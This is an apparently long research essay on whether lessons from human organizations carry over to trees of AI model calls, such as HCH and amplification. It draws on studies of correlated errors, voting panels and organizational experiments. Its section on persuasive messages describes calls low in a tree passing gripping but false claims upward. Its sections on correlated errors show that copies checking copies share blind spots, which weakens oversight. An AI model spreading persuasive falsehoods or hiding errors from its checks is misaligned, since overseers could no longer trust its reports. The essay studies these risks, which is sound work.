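Training a neural network means adjusting a long list of weights, θ, to make an error f(θ) small. The gradient g is the list of slopes, which give the effect of a small change in each weight. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each weight changes. After a small step p, the error is about

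f(θ + p) ≈ f(θ) + gᵀp + ½pᵀHp,

and, where this surface curves upward, the best step solves Hp = −g. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing them down. It needs only the product of H with one direction v at a time, which two gradients and a small number ε supply:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε.

A standard procedure then uses a series of such products to find a good step.

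One of Yudkowsky's agents could work out that fraction by evening if someone supplied the numbers. Inventing it would be harder, because the inventor must already think easily about slopes of slopes and see why the full table is unnecessary. Notes don't obviously help, because even if an agent somehow reached calculus and wrote down what it had found, the next morning's reader would know only arithmetic. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that one-day agents with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

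Yudkowsky added that more thinking helps only if the thinker keeps improving. The Go program AlphaGo could learn from its own longer searches because the rules of Go determine who has won. He imagined a network that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, but only up to a plateau. Training it to imitate its own longer runs would bring it only to that plateau, because it would have no outside check on which moves were better. Christiano agreed that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as she likes. But he expected people, even those with only short turns, to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face.

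Christiano wanted experiments to settle the disagreement, but not with this example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought trees could do things that seemed to him even harder than that. For models that already know calculus, a fair test would need a concept as new as information entropy was when Claude Shannon invented it in 1948. Byrnes uses Shannon's invention as an example of work that seems hard to divide.

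### Persuasive messages that rise through the tree

Even if the calls can do the work, the answers that reach the top may not be the best ones. *Unconscious Economics*, a post that Wentworth cited, lists three ways incentives shape behavior. People may respond to them deliberately, rewards may strengthen habits without anyone noticing, or selection may favor whoever already behaves in the rewarded way, which requires no bad intentions.

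Wentworth applied this to the messages in HCH. A member far down the tree ignores its subtask and instead answers, with a gripping argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know X. Its parent passes the message up, and so does the next. An exponentially large tree produces many such messages, and members must keep choosing which to forward. The messages that reach the top are the ones members find hardest to leave out, whether or not they are true.

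The size of the effect depends on how often parents give in. Suppose each parent has b children, the tree has d levels below the top, a fraction p of the leaves produce a gripping message, and each call above them, including the top one, keeps it with probability c. The expected number in the final answer is

p × (bc)ᵈ.

A tree with ten branches at each of six levels has a million leaves. If one leaf in 10,000 produces a gripping message and each parent keeps it half the time, about 1.6 of these messages are expected to reach the final answer. An ordinary finding that each parent keeps one time in ten has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it, so only one of a million such findings is expected to survive. If parents keep a gripping message only one time in 20, bc, the number of branches times the chance that a parent keeps the message, falls to 0.5, and such messages become rarer at each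 level up. Enlarging the tree therefore increases the danger if bc is above 1 and reduces it if bc is below 1. The formula assumes that parents choose independently, which is too optimistic for copies of one model, because an argument that fools one copy will probably fool the next.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful about trees, agreed that selection could become a major problem, but he didn't think the evidence from real organizations showed that selection alone would make teams worthless. Another commenter suggested placing the people in a laboratory, where experiments could expose false claims before they spread. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic, though he expected people to avoid the tests most likely to prove them wrong.

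He also imagined a tree made entirely of John Wentworths. He thought they would watch for messages of this kind, and that most would politely refuse to run a bureaucracy at all. He expected them to do fine as a looser society of small teams, with forums and bounties for solving problems. But he distrusted this picture, because most people probably believe an organization of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and he thought most of them were wrong.

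## The view that identical copies escape the troubles of bureaucracies

Wentworth distrusted his own picture of a tree of John Wentworths. Shah tried the same exercise and expected a coalition of Rohins to do much better than one Rohin, as long as the copies had time to learn a common way of working and adapt it to their needs.

Shah had four reasons to think human offices are a poor guide to such a tree. Typical office workers do not pursue their organization's goals, while copies of one model can all have the same aim. A designer can work out a detailed protocol once and give it to every copy, while a company has to teach it to each employee. Repeated amplification produces trees far larger than any company. Finally, outsiders watch large organizations and impose rules on them that small teams can ignore, and Shah did not expect this to happen to a tree.

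### Shared aims and the need for prices

Shah's base agent is an AI system rather than a simulated office worker. It learns a task from human demonstrations or ratings and, he hopes, just tries to do that task, without a person's other wants. He called producing such an agent the hard part, but treated it as a separate question from how well many of them would work together. He thought even agents with human desires would have less politics if they were all identical.

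Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, supported this view with an argument from economics. Theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources assume that participants want different things. If everyone had the same interests, most transaction costs, such as those of negotiating and policing contracts, would vanish. The theories would then give no reason for large hierarchical firms to exist, since people could sell their work to each other as independent contractors. Monopolies would do no harm either, because a monopolist who cared about its customers as much as itself would not price out people willing to pay more than the product costs to make.

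Dai had already used a similar idea in a 2019 forecast, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. He argued that copies of one artificial general intelligence, all loyal to a single person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than companies own today. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He describes a firm whose millions of copies share ideas instantly and preserve all their tacit knowledge, the know-how people use without putting it into words. But that firm has a common memory, which a bare tree of calls lacks even when the calls share an aim.

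Wentworth had also studied the theory of the firm, but drew a different lesson from it. He thought a major limit on groups is credit assignment, or working out whose contribution led to which result. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, but Wentworth argued that people who all want the same thing still need this information.

A member of the Lightcone team gave two examples from groups whose members trusted each other. Early in the pandemic, the members of a shared house spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Everyone reported honestly, and the negotiating mostly stopped. At work, colleagues put a price on requests such as staying late for a meeting, and the person asking sometimes learned from the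 price of a burden they had not thought of.

Dai accepted this but pointed out that conflicting interests add a further loss. Suppose a late meeting is worth $100 to the person asking for it and costs the colleague $80. If both are honest, they might settle on a payment of $90. If the asker claims the meeting is worth only $70 and the colleague claims it costs $95, it doesn't happen, and $20 of value is lost. Copies with a single aim would not bluff, but they would still have to find out the two true figures.

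The same need arises inside a tree. Suppose the tree that compares infusion pumps has 300 calls left, and the branches on servicing costs and on incident reports each request 200. Both have the goal of finding the right pump, but neither has information about how the other would use the calls. Each could estimate how much another hundred calls would improve the final recommendation, and the parent could allocate the calls to the branch with the higher estimate. These estimates work as prices. Neither branch has a reason to exaggerate, though each may misjudge how much its own question matters.

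Dai thought a tree could do such detailed work because its labor is practically free. He was skeptical of HCH himself, but he felt that Wentworth had not explained why shared aims and unlimited free labor would not be enough. Wentworth's partial answer was that companies could already hire far more coordinators than they do, which suggests that extra ones soon stop helping. He acknowledged that managers may hire too few because coordinators would compete with them for influence, and that good ones are very expensive. He also expected some distortion even without conflicts of interest, because people tend to bury evidence against their own answers by reflex. A model that imitates people may pick up that habit.

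### One manual for every copy

Wentworth accepted Shah's point about the shared protocol. He added that if HCH depends on this advantage, the proposals should make it central, and that researchers should give high priority to testing it on people.

William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, described three ways to picture the human inside HCH, which differ in how much someone has prepared in advance. He named one after Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. In it, a hired worker, Bob, receives a question, thinks briefly, asks other workers subquestions and writes an answer. Bob's good intentions and human way of reasoning are supposed to keep the system safe. Saunders found this argument incomplete, because a large system of well-meaning Bobs might still hand control to an unsafe process.

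In the lookup table picture, a safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions. For each one, the team lists the subquestions to ask and writes simple code that combines the answers. The "human" then only looks up the right entry.

The overseer's manual lies between these. Alice's team writes instructions for splitting questions, tests them on people like Bob and monitors his work. Saunders compared Bob to a translator. A table giving the German for every possible ten-word English sentence would be too large to store, but a trained person can translate any of them. Bob can also understand a sentence with a typo that would make a table lookup fail.

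A manual could do part of what culture does in a company. It could require every call to report any danger it notices, whatever it was asked, and every top call to check whether the requested quantity makes sense. In the pump purchase, calls following those two rules might have caught both the risk of mixing up the tubing and the doubtful figure of 200. The hospital's buyer took eleven years to acquire such habits, but Alice's team could give them to every copy in a day and test each revision of the manual on old purchases.

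Suppose a protocol takes 1,000 hours to design and an employee needs 40 hours to learn it. A company with 10,000 employees spends 401,000 hours on design and training, while a designer of AI calls spends only the 1,000 hours on design. But stateless calls have to read the protocol's manual every time. A 20,000-token manual fills a fifth of a 100,000-token context, so a parent that could combine 50 answers of 2,000 tokens can combine only 40. If 2,500 leaves each read the manual, they process 50 million tokens of it to answer one question. Developers can train the rules into the model instead, but then supervisors can no longer check them by reading the prompt.

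One commenter objected that Alice's team would have to foresee every serious reasoning error, a burden Christiano's approach seemed to remove. Saunders partly agreed. The lookup table needs a fix for every mistake. Bob can notice some mistakes himself, but not many if he sees only a little text at a time. A bad rule also spreads as easily as a good one, since copies of one model will probably all apply it the same way, whereas some employees will ignore a foolish instruction or complain about it.

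### Size, outside rules and checking

Shah noted that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. He expected such a system to have strategies that no human organization could try. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any idea by saying everything might change at a scale nobody has seen.

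Shah agreed that size is a reason for hope only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones. Over 100 doublings, a 1 percent improvement per doubling multiplies the quality of the work by 2.7, while a 1 percent decline per doubling leaves only 37 percent of it. The argument from size therefore depends on the other differences. Shah thought small human teams beat individuals, and Wentworth likewise expected a small team of his own copies to do far better than he would alone. Wentworth called copying people a potential game changer, but he thought HCH was a terrible way to organize the copies.

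Freedom from outside rules is the weakest of the four differences when a tree is meant for oversight. A commenter suggested that safety measures, such as requiring each call to keep its work transparent, might burden a tree as regulations burden a company. Shah replied that outsiders pay little attention when they impose rules on bureaucracies, while the people who train a model would think carefully about their feedback. Even so, supervisors impose rules on the tree when they keep contexts small and isolate the calls.

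Joe Collman defended HCH and wanted it to spend over 99 percent of its effort on catching mistakes, which no company could do. He thought the evidence from bureaucracies suggested that HCH would be inefficient, not incapable. With distillation, the extra checking would only multiply the training effort by a constant. Calls could also follow pointers back to the parent's question and ask what it meant. Collman was less confident about practical amplification, which would not have the resources for such elaborate structures. Wentworth objected that the person at the top must still choose to spend effort this way and know how to make the checks useful.

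Checking by copies has another limit, which is that the copies share the same blind spots. If each copy catches a mistake half the time, ten independent checks miss about one mistake in a thousand. But if one mistake in 20 falls in a shared blind spot, no copy will catch it, and even ten thousand checks will leave 5 percent of the mistakes in place.

### Copies that err together

Sameness gives the copies a common aim, but it also gives them common mistakes, which is the main objection to this view. Suppose n answers to a question have the same variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter, and each pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

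s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. Since m independent answers would have a variance of s²/m, the n correlated answers are worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent answers, 100 are worth 3.26, and no number is worth more than 1/r, about 3.3.

For copies of one model, r can be much higher than 0.3. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies gave the equivalent of about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent compared with a single answer. If a model's repeated answers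 to a question had not tended to err in the same direction, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

Voting has a similar limit. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gathered 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers. The researchers estimated ρ, the correlation between the underlying leanings that produce the votes. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00. For models from different families it was about 0.6 on average. In their simplest model, if each voter is right with probability p, the error of an endlessly large majority is

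Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, an infinite committee is still wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one member.

Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But one pair from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even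 after the researchers allowed for shared company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers measured

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracy. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model, for instance, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that was actually more accurate. A copy that checks another copy is the extreme case of such resemblance.

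People share mistakes too, so models should be compared with groups of people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

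Kohli estimated that human panels on three such tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. But he simulated those panels by drawing ten labels at random from a large pool of annotators. Employees who trained together and talk every day may be more alike than those annotators.

| Whose errors | Pairwise correlation | Most that any number of them is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 1.1 |
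| Different models, rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 1.7 |
| Three models, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.6 |
| Human forecasters, as cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.3 to 10 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Many of the models are also well behind today's best. Fortuna and Bertalanič used small models with extended reasoning switched off, and Kohli's panel included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

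These numbers apply most directly when several calls answer the same question, as in voting and checking. In a decomposition tree, most siblings answer different questions, so an error in one may not recur in the next. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical analysis of agent trees, therefore treats r as the correlation between siblings whose outputs the same parent combines. That correlation can still be high when the siblings do the same kind of work. If a model tends to treat "user error" in an incident report as harmless, all thirty leaves that read the pump reports will omit cases in which a confusing design caused the error. The nurse, the engineer and the storekeeper would be less likely to share that habit.

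### What other prompts, tools and models recover

Changing the prompt or the temperature does little to make the models' votes more independent. When Kohli rephrased the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, his panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94, because they made the same mistakes more often.

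Different ways of splitting the problem may help slightly. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five models its own template for breaking an estimate into parts, the team's error fell by 4.6 percent. The gain was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for the number of prompt changes they had tested.

In the same experiments, a calculator made the estimates worse. The models listed factors for the tool to multiply, but the factors were often wrong, and multiplying them led to larger errors than a single bad guess. Search has a similar weakness if every model reads the same results. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models with retrieved evidence had error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. A tool helps with a shared blind spot only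 if it supplies information that the models lack and don't all misread in the same way.

Mixing base models gives a more reliable gain. In the estimation study, a mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than the average of their single-model teams, but it did not beat the team made up only of copies of the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting does not reveal which one. These comparisons are a little unfair to mixtures, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers have been checked. A supervisor without an answer key might reasonably prefer the mixture.

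Choosing a panel's members carefully works better than adding more. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes when the study counted right and wrong answers. Replacing at most two members of a panel of five or seven raised a measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The swaps helped because the strong models had been duplicating each other, even though the removed models ranked among the six most accurate individually and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

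Some kinds of work benefit more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three versions of programs written by AI agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also warns that voting cannot fix a mistaken specification, because every version follows it. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared three models on open-ended optimization problems. Their scores were almost uncorrelated on one task, negatively correlated on another, and had correlations of 0.38 to 0.50 on a third. These results suggest that high correlation is not universal, though uncorrelated scores are weaker evidence of independence than different wrong answers to the same question.

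A mixed tree loses some of what Shah valued. Alice's team would have to test its manual on every base model, and models from different companies may interpret the aim differently. Five rounds of testing are still far less work than training 10,000 employees, so a shared protocol would save most of the effort even in a mixed tree.

### How to measure what shared aims are worth

Dai and Wentworth disagree about how much of a divided group's shortfall disappears when its members want the same thing. One way to estimate this is to give human teams a design problem with a known best answer and split the facts among each team's departments. Some teams' members would be paid for the joint result, and others for their own department's result. All teams would have the same time and the same channels for messages. A solver who sees all the facts would provide the benchmark score. If that solver scores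 90, the teams with conflicting pay score 50 and the teams with common pay score 70, shared aims recover half of the gap. Dai's reading of the economic theories implies that shared aims would recover nearly the whole gap, while Wentworth's experience with startups suggests they would recover little of it.

Researchers could repeat this with copies of one model, instructing them to serve either the whole project or separate departments. Letting calls bid for extra time would test Wentworth's claim about prices, because if the problem is a lack of information, bids should help even calls that share an aim. Replacing some copies with equally accurate models from another family, under the same manual, would show how much the copies' shared mistakes offset the benefit of their shared aims.

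## The view that organization theory applies to some functions and not others

Organization theory covers many separate topics, from how a firm divides its work to why its employees stay loyal. Some researchers expect only part of it to apply to AI systems. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls a group of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue", where an agent is a model with a role, instructions and often some tools.

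According to Liu, such groups share five problems with firms: dividing work into roles, coordinating parts that depend on each other, repeating routines, moving information across boundaries, and producing results that can't be attributed to any single member. But they lack the social foundations that firms use to solve these problems, such as motivation, identity, trust, and socialization (the process by which newcomers pick up a group's habits). For example, an auditor checks figures partly to meet professional expectations, whereas a reviewing agent checks them because its prompt and permissions make it do so.

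Liu's main concept is contextual transaction cost, the cost of making information usable on the other side of a boundary. It includes tokens and delay, details lost in summaries, shifts in meaning, and the work of checking. Adding agents pays off when

gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and checking > contextual transaction cost + computing cost + governance risk,

where each term is the change that the extra agents bring. In the pump purchase, the answer "$5 a set" was cheap to pass upward, but it left out that pump B accepts no other tubing.

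Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organization and gave each form a single score combining quality, success and cost. Compared with a single expert, a hierarchy under a manager scored 7.9 points lower and a debating committee 12.7 points lower. A shared memory scored 7.6 points higher, and a system that chose its form for each task scored 11.4 points higher. The simulation calculated these scores from assumed costs and benefits, without having a model perform the tasks, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

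### Limited attention as a reason for structure

The view rests on a premise from *Organizations*, a 1958 book by James March and Herbert Simon. People have bounded rationality, meaning they can attend to only a few things at once and can't work out every consequence. March and Simon wrote that without such limits "there could be no stable organizational structure". In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe two ways structure helps. Decisions higher up narrow the choices below, and division of labor reduces the number of things each person must watch. The drawback is selective perception, since executives tend to see the parts of a situation that concern their own department.

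Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that a model's context window is a limit of the same kind. He also retells Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One assembles each watch in one sequence and has to start again after any interruption. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins the groups. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent per part, the first has about a 0.004 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of finishing a watch without interruption. The second has a 90 percent chance of finishing any group of ten, and works about 4,000 times faster overall. The parable fits a tree of calls well because calls also lose their unfinished work when they end.

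But limited attention explains only part of what firms do. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) distinguishes two questions. Simon asked why organizations are more rational than their members, and March asked why they are less rational. March's answer was that members have conflicting interests, so they distort information to sway decisions, and managers spend much of their time holding coalitions together. Gibbons thinks an organization can be both more and less rational than its members, but he finds March's question more useful for understanding real firms.

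If he is right, much of what firms do is a response to conflicts that copies of one model with a common aim might not have. The existing theory that comes closest to describing a tree of such copies is the team theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner. In it, the members of a team all want the same outcome, but they must use resources to acquire, process and communicate information.

### Principles adapted to machines

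Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, want to keep organization science but adapt it. They count a principle H as constructive if it beats a baseline principle H₀ on average over a set of tasks:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)],

where S is the system and R measures its performance. Each principle therefore has to earn its place on particular tasks. They argue that agents cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organization they are supposed to emulate, partly because models play their roles inconsistently over long conversations. Agents also have options that firms lack, such as starting more copies that share one long-term memory.

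Xian and colleagues borrow partly from research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. These organizations are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, and alert to front-line operations. Xian and colleagues propose but do not test a version of each habit for agents that write software. Preoccupation with failure becomes giving the highest reward only when the whole program runs. Reluctance to simplify becomes running code before committing a change, and alertness to front-line operations becomes having several agents examine critical parts. This last design also depends on those agents making different mistakes, which copies of one model rarely do.

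Waites makes the stronger claim that structure can make a group reliable even when its members are not. In his writing system, a Composer drafts a text, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. A human reviewer could break a rule against looking at the sources, but the Critic can't because the program gives it no function for opening them.

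Over 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator judged that 52 percent of the documents it checked contained unsupported claims. In the 98 projects with complete reviews, the Critic's scores rose by an average of 79 percent from first to last draft. Both figures come from the system's own judges, and Waites had no single-agent baseline. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, and the system drafted the paper about itself. The results show that the system rejects and revises drafts, but not how much of its reliability comes from its structure. Waites calls for controlled comparisons.

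### A company hierarchy that answers questions

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) copies a company more literally. A chief executive, a technology chief and an operations chief plan the work. A drafter, a reviewer and sometimes a specialist carry it out, and two more officers prepare the final answer and check its format. The paper compares this structure with a flat team, where agents in nearly all the same roles talked as peers.

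The researchers used three tests. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs, MuSR requires reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 includes questions whose answers aren't in the given passage. The table gives scores out of 100 for the flat team, then for the hierarchy.

| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
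| MuSR | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |

The hierarchy also used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens than the flat team. A likely reason is that the flat team's members all worked from one shared conversation, while the hierarchy passed on less. The hierarchy scored higher than a single agent on every test with every model, but used 4 to 22 times as many tokens. On MuSiQue, for instance, GPT-5 mini scored 51.3 alone and 69.0 in the hierarchy. In Liu's simulation, by contrast, the hierarchy did worse than a single expert even on quality alone. Scores from real models are better evidence than assumed costs, though they don't show what a single agent could do with the same number of tokens.

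The gains on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 may come partly from formatting. Both tests score an answer by its word overlap with the correct one. If the correct answer is "1912", the reply "It sank in 1912" contains it but earns only 40 percent. A hierarchy that ends with an officer in charge of the answer's format has an advantage here, though the flat team had the same officer as one of its peers. The hierarchy also gained on SQuAD 2.0 by declining more of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5 mini declined 23 percent of them in the hierarchy and 3 percent in the flat team, which can explain at most 20 points of its 35-point gain on that test.

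Some results were steadier than others. Llama's score on MuSiQue had a standard deviation of 14.7 points between runs, almost as large as its 18-point gain, and Wang and colleagues say they did not examine stability across repeated runs. Different models also divided the work differently under the same organization chart. On SQuAD 2.0, GPT-5 mini usually gave the drafting to a worker described as a domain expert, while GPT-OSS-120B usually chose one described as good at reasoning. Testing a version with the same layers but no job titles would show whether the resemblance to a company matters.

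### Moving the accountable role

Many companies name one person as accountable for each piece of work. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how doing this affects a team of models. They kept the team, its models and its method of combining answers fixed, and named the team's Chair, its Critic or nobody as accountable. They ran each condition three times on ten questions.

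When the team voted or debated, the program never read the label, so the three versions were the same system. Their scores in a single run still differed by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any smaller difference in a single run could therefore be noise.

A method called Blender does use the label, because the accountable agent writes the final answer. The Chair ran on the model GLM-5.2 and the Critic on a DeepSeek model. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, moving the label from the Chair to the Critic raised the score from 0.34 to 0.42 in one set of three runs and from 0.34 to 0.48 in a second set. The score was higher with the label on the Critic in all six runs. If the label made no difference, the same agent would come out ahead in all six about one time in 32, so this is moderate evidence that the label matters. Under another method, the same agent wrote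 the final answer wherever the label was. Scores varied there too, but their order kept changing.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the better writer was always the model that did better alone. It was on one of the three tests in the first repeat, all three in the second, and one in the third. The better placement also changed when they assigned different models to the roles. They concluded that designers can't fix the best placement in advance and have to test it again for each set of models.

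The label mattered because it changed which model wrote the answer. An accountable manager may check a report more carefully because she could lose her job over a mistake, but nothing in the experiment gave a model such a reason.

### Testing a lesson by its cause

A list of similarities between trees and firms doesn't predict which lessons will fail, which is the weakness of the partial-analogue view. Both have to coordinate work, but no one could have predicted from this that a company hierarchy would help GPT-OSS-120B on MuSiQue and hurt it on MuSR.

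A more useful way to test whether an organizational lesson transfers is to identify what causes the problem it solves in firms, and check whether that cause is also present in the tree. If it is absent, the lesson misleads.

Human organizations and trees of AI calls both have to do dependent tasks in order. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) borrows a distinction from organization theory between work that can be done side by side and work in which one step needs the result of another. Its system, ORCH, gives each kind its own type of manager. Ji, Hyun and Chen tested ORCH on 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 agents. Someone has to find a fire before helicopters can take crews to it, whether the crews are people or models. With hierarchies designed by a human expert, ORCH's final scores averaged 64 percent higher than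 those of four earlier systems, and its advantage did not differ significantly across eight models. The managers also received regular reports and revised their plans, so the ordering of tasks may not explain the whole gain.

Someone still has to recognize the dependencies. Hierarchies designed by the expert succeeded in 53 percent of runs. Those designed by a model succeeded in 42 percent when a second model criticized the design and in 35 percent without that criticism. These results fit Wentworth's view that good divisions of work are hard to find.

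Fixed job roles probably address a problem that AI models don't have. People specialize partly because retraining is slow, while a model can be an architect in one task and an analyst in the next. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, therefore considers fixed roles a human limitation that designers copy for no reason. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles, a judging model scored them 0.875, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned the roles. DeepSeek and GLM-5 agents gained about 12 percent.

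But the agents who chose their roles also saw all the finished work of the agents before them, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel. In a separate experiment, GLM-5 agents did 9.6 percent worse when they chose their roles than when their roles were fixed. Seeing earlier work may therefore explain more of the gain than freedom to choose a role.

| Organizational lesson | Cause in firms | Is the cause present in a bare tree? |
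|---|---|---|
| Give each member a limited part of the problem | Limited attention | Yes, as bounded context |
| Save intermediate results | Interruptions destroy unfinished work | Yes, a call keeps nothing after it ends |
| Do dependent steps in order | One step needs another's result | Yes |
| Keep people in fixed specialties | Retraining is slow | No, one model can take any role |
| Name an accountable manager | She has a career to protect | No |
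| Limit lobbying of superiors | Members want different things | Not if the calls share an aim |
| Keep shifts short | Fatigue | No |

A lesson may still apply when its original cause is absent, because something else in the tree may create the same problem. Calls don't get tired, but their recall gets worse as their context fills up, so keeping each one short still makes sense. Calls without ambitions may still pass gripping but false messages upward, as Wentworth feared, so a tree may need limits on persuasion even without lobbying.

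A cause can also be present to a different degree. A manager's working hours limit how many people she can supervise, and a call's context limits how many answers it can combine. A tree of calls therefore needs a limit on how many answers go to one call, but that limit can't be copied from the number used for managers.

The hardest part is knowing the cause of a practice, since it may have several. A rule that restricts the flow of information may save managers' attention. It may also stop employees from lobbying them, as in an economic model by Powell that Gibbons describes. Researchers can separate such explanations by changing the suspected cause and measuring whether the benefit changes. Suppose a tree must answer questions about 400,000 tokens of documents. If splitting the work helps because attention is limited, it should help much less when each call can read a million tokens than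 when it can read 100,000. Similarly, if Waites's Critic is useful because it can't see the sources, showing them to it should make its judgments worse.

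## Tests with people who see only a fragment of the task

Researchers can test what memory and shared background contribute to divided work by having people work without them. Ought tried this between 2018 and 2020 with programmers, readers and judges. Researchers on crowd work, in which strangers do small paid jobs through a website, have tried it too, though mostly to learn how to organize online labor.

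### Programming in ten-minute turns

Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on amplification, proposed a game in which each player would get ten minutes on a hard programming problem and then email the next player whatever that player should see. He guessed that building the visible part of a website would take less than twice as long this way. But he doubted that any number of ten-minute copies of himself could translate a complicated sentence into good French.

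Ought ran the game, called Relay, from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, built a website with a code editor and a shared document for notes. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually need a short program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Let W(n, k) be the number of ways to write n using no number larger than k. A sum either contains k or doesn't, so

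W(n, k) = W(n, k − 1) + W(n − k, k),

and the answer is W(100, 99). A player who finds this rule can leave it in the notes, and the next player can turn it into code without knowing where it came from.

Goldhaber and his colleague Owain Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. In the relay, 103 programmers volunteered and started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They solved four in 48 hours of work.

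Those 48 hours amount to about 288 turns, or seven per problem. Participants therefore spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, about as long as one person might have needed. Many chains ended before anyone could tell whether they would have succeeded.

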